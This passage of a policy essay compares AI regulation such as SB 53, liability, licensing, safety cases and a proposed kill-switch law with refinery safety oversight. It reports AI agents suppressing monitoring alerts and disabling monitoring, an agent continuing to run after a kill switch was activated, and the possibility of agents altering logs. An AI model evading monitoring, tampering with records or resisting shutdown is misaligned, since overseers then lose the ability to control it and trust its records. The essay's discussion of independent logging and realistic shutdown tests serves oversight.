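The refinery comparison is weakest where the model can affect the evidence, since a corroded pipe does not change the reading on its gauge. According to the complaint the Associated Press describes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI later published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

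False records have also misled people at refineries, as with the instrument checks at Texas City. But an investigator could question the supervisors who signed those records. If an AI agent has altered or turned off a log, the developer's staff may sincerely believe they followed the plan. Inspectors would need records the model cannot access, such as network data collected by a separate system. They should also ask when a safeguard last caught a deliberate attempt to defeat it, because a long period without alerts could mean either that the models behaved well or that the monitoring failed.

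### The case for other kinds of rules

Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 partly as a way to learn. They argue that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions while the state collects evidence for later policy, following the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer and colleagues think further steps should follow, and they want the state to get better information on serious incidents and build its ability to evaluate models. Their argument is persuasive for a first law, but less so if the state learns mainly from what developers choose to report.

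Some critics would rather hold developers liable for harm. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected a coordinated slowdown and pointed to the liability that developers face if their models do damage. Liability avoids arguments over whether a company followed its plan, and it gives the company a reason to fix dangers that no inspector knows about. But it works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. West Fertilizer's insurance covered less than 1 percent of the losses from its explosion. A developer with $500 million in revenue could easily be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe as defined in SB 53.

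Licensing would require a decision before a model is released. The federal government has already done something like this without a licensing law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to two Anthropic models, according to aicentral's *Thinking Outside the Box*. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had called an earlier request that Anthropic limit access to a model "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Formal licensing would at least give developers published criteria and a way to appeal, but officials would need the expertise to judge a model before it was in wide use.

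A safety case could supply the evidence for that judgment. OpenAI has proposed making one before it trains a new model, which thezvi considers much better than current practice but possibly not enough. If OpenAI both wrote and approved the safety case, the process would lack the main safeguard of the British system, a regulator that can reject the case. The case would also be prone to confirmation bias, because the engineers arguing that training was safe would work for the company that wanted to proceed.

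Fixed rules suit safeguards that every developer needs. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, and those that refused would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. aicentral reports that the bill would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

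Such a rule is closer to requiring sprinklers in a fertilizer store than to requiring a hazard analysis. An inspector could order a test and see whether the model stops, but the test would have to be realistic. According to Tom's Hardware, one OpenAI agent kept running after staff activated a kill switch. A company can install the right device, whether a relief valve or a kill switch, and still have it fail in an emergency.
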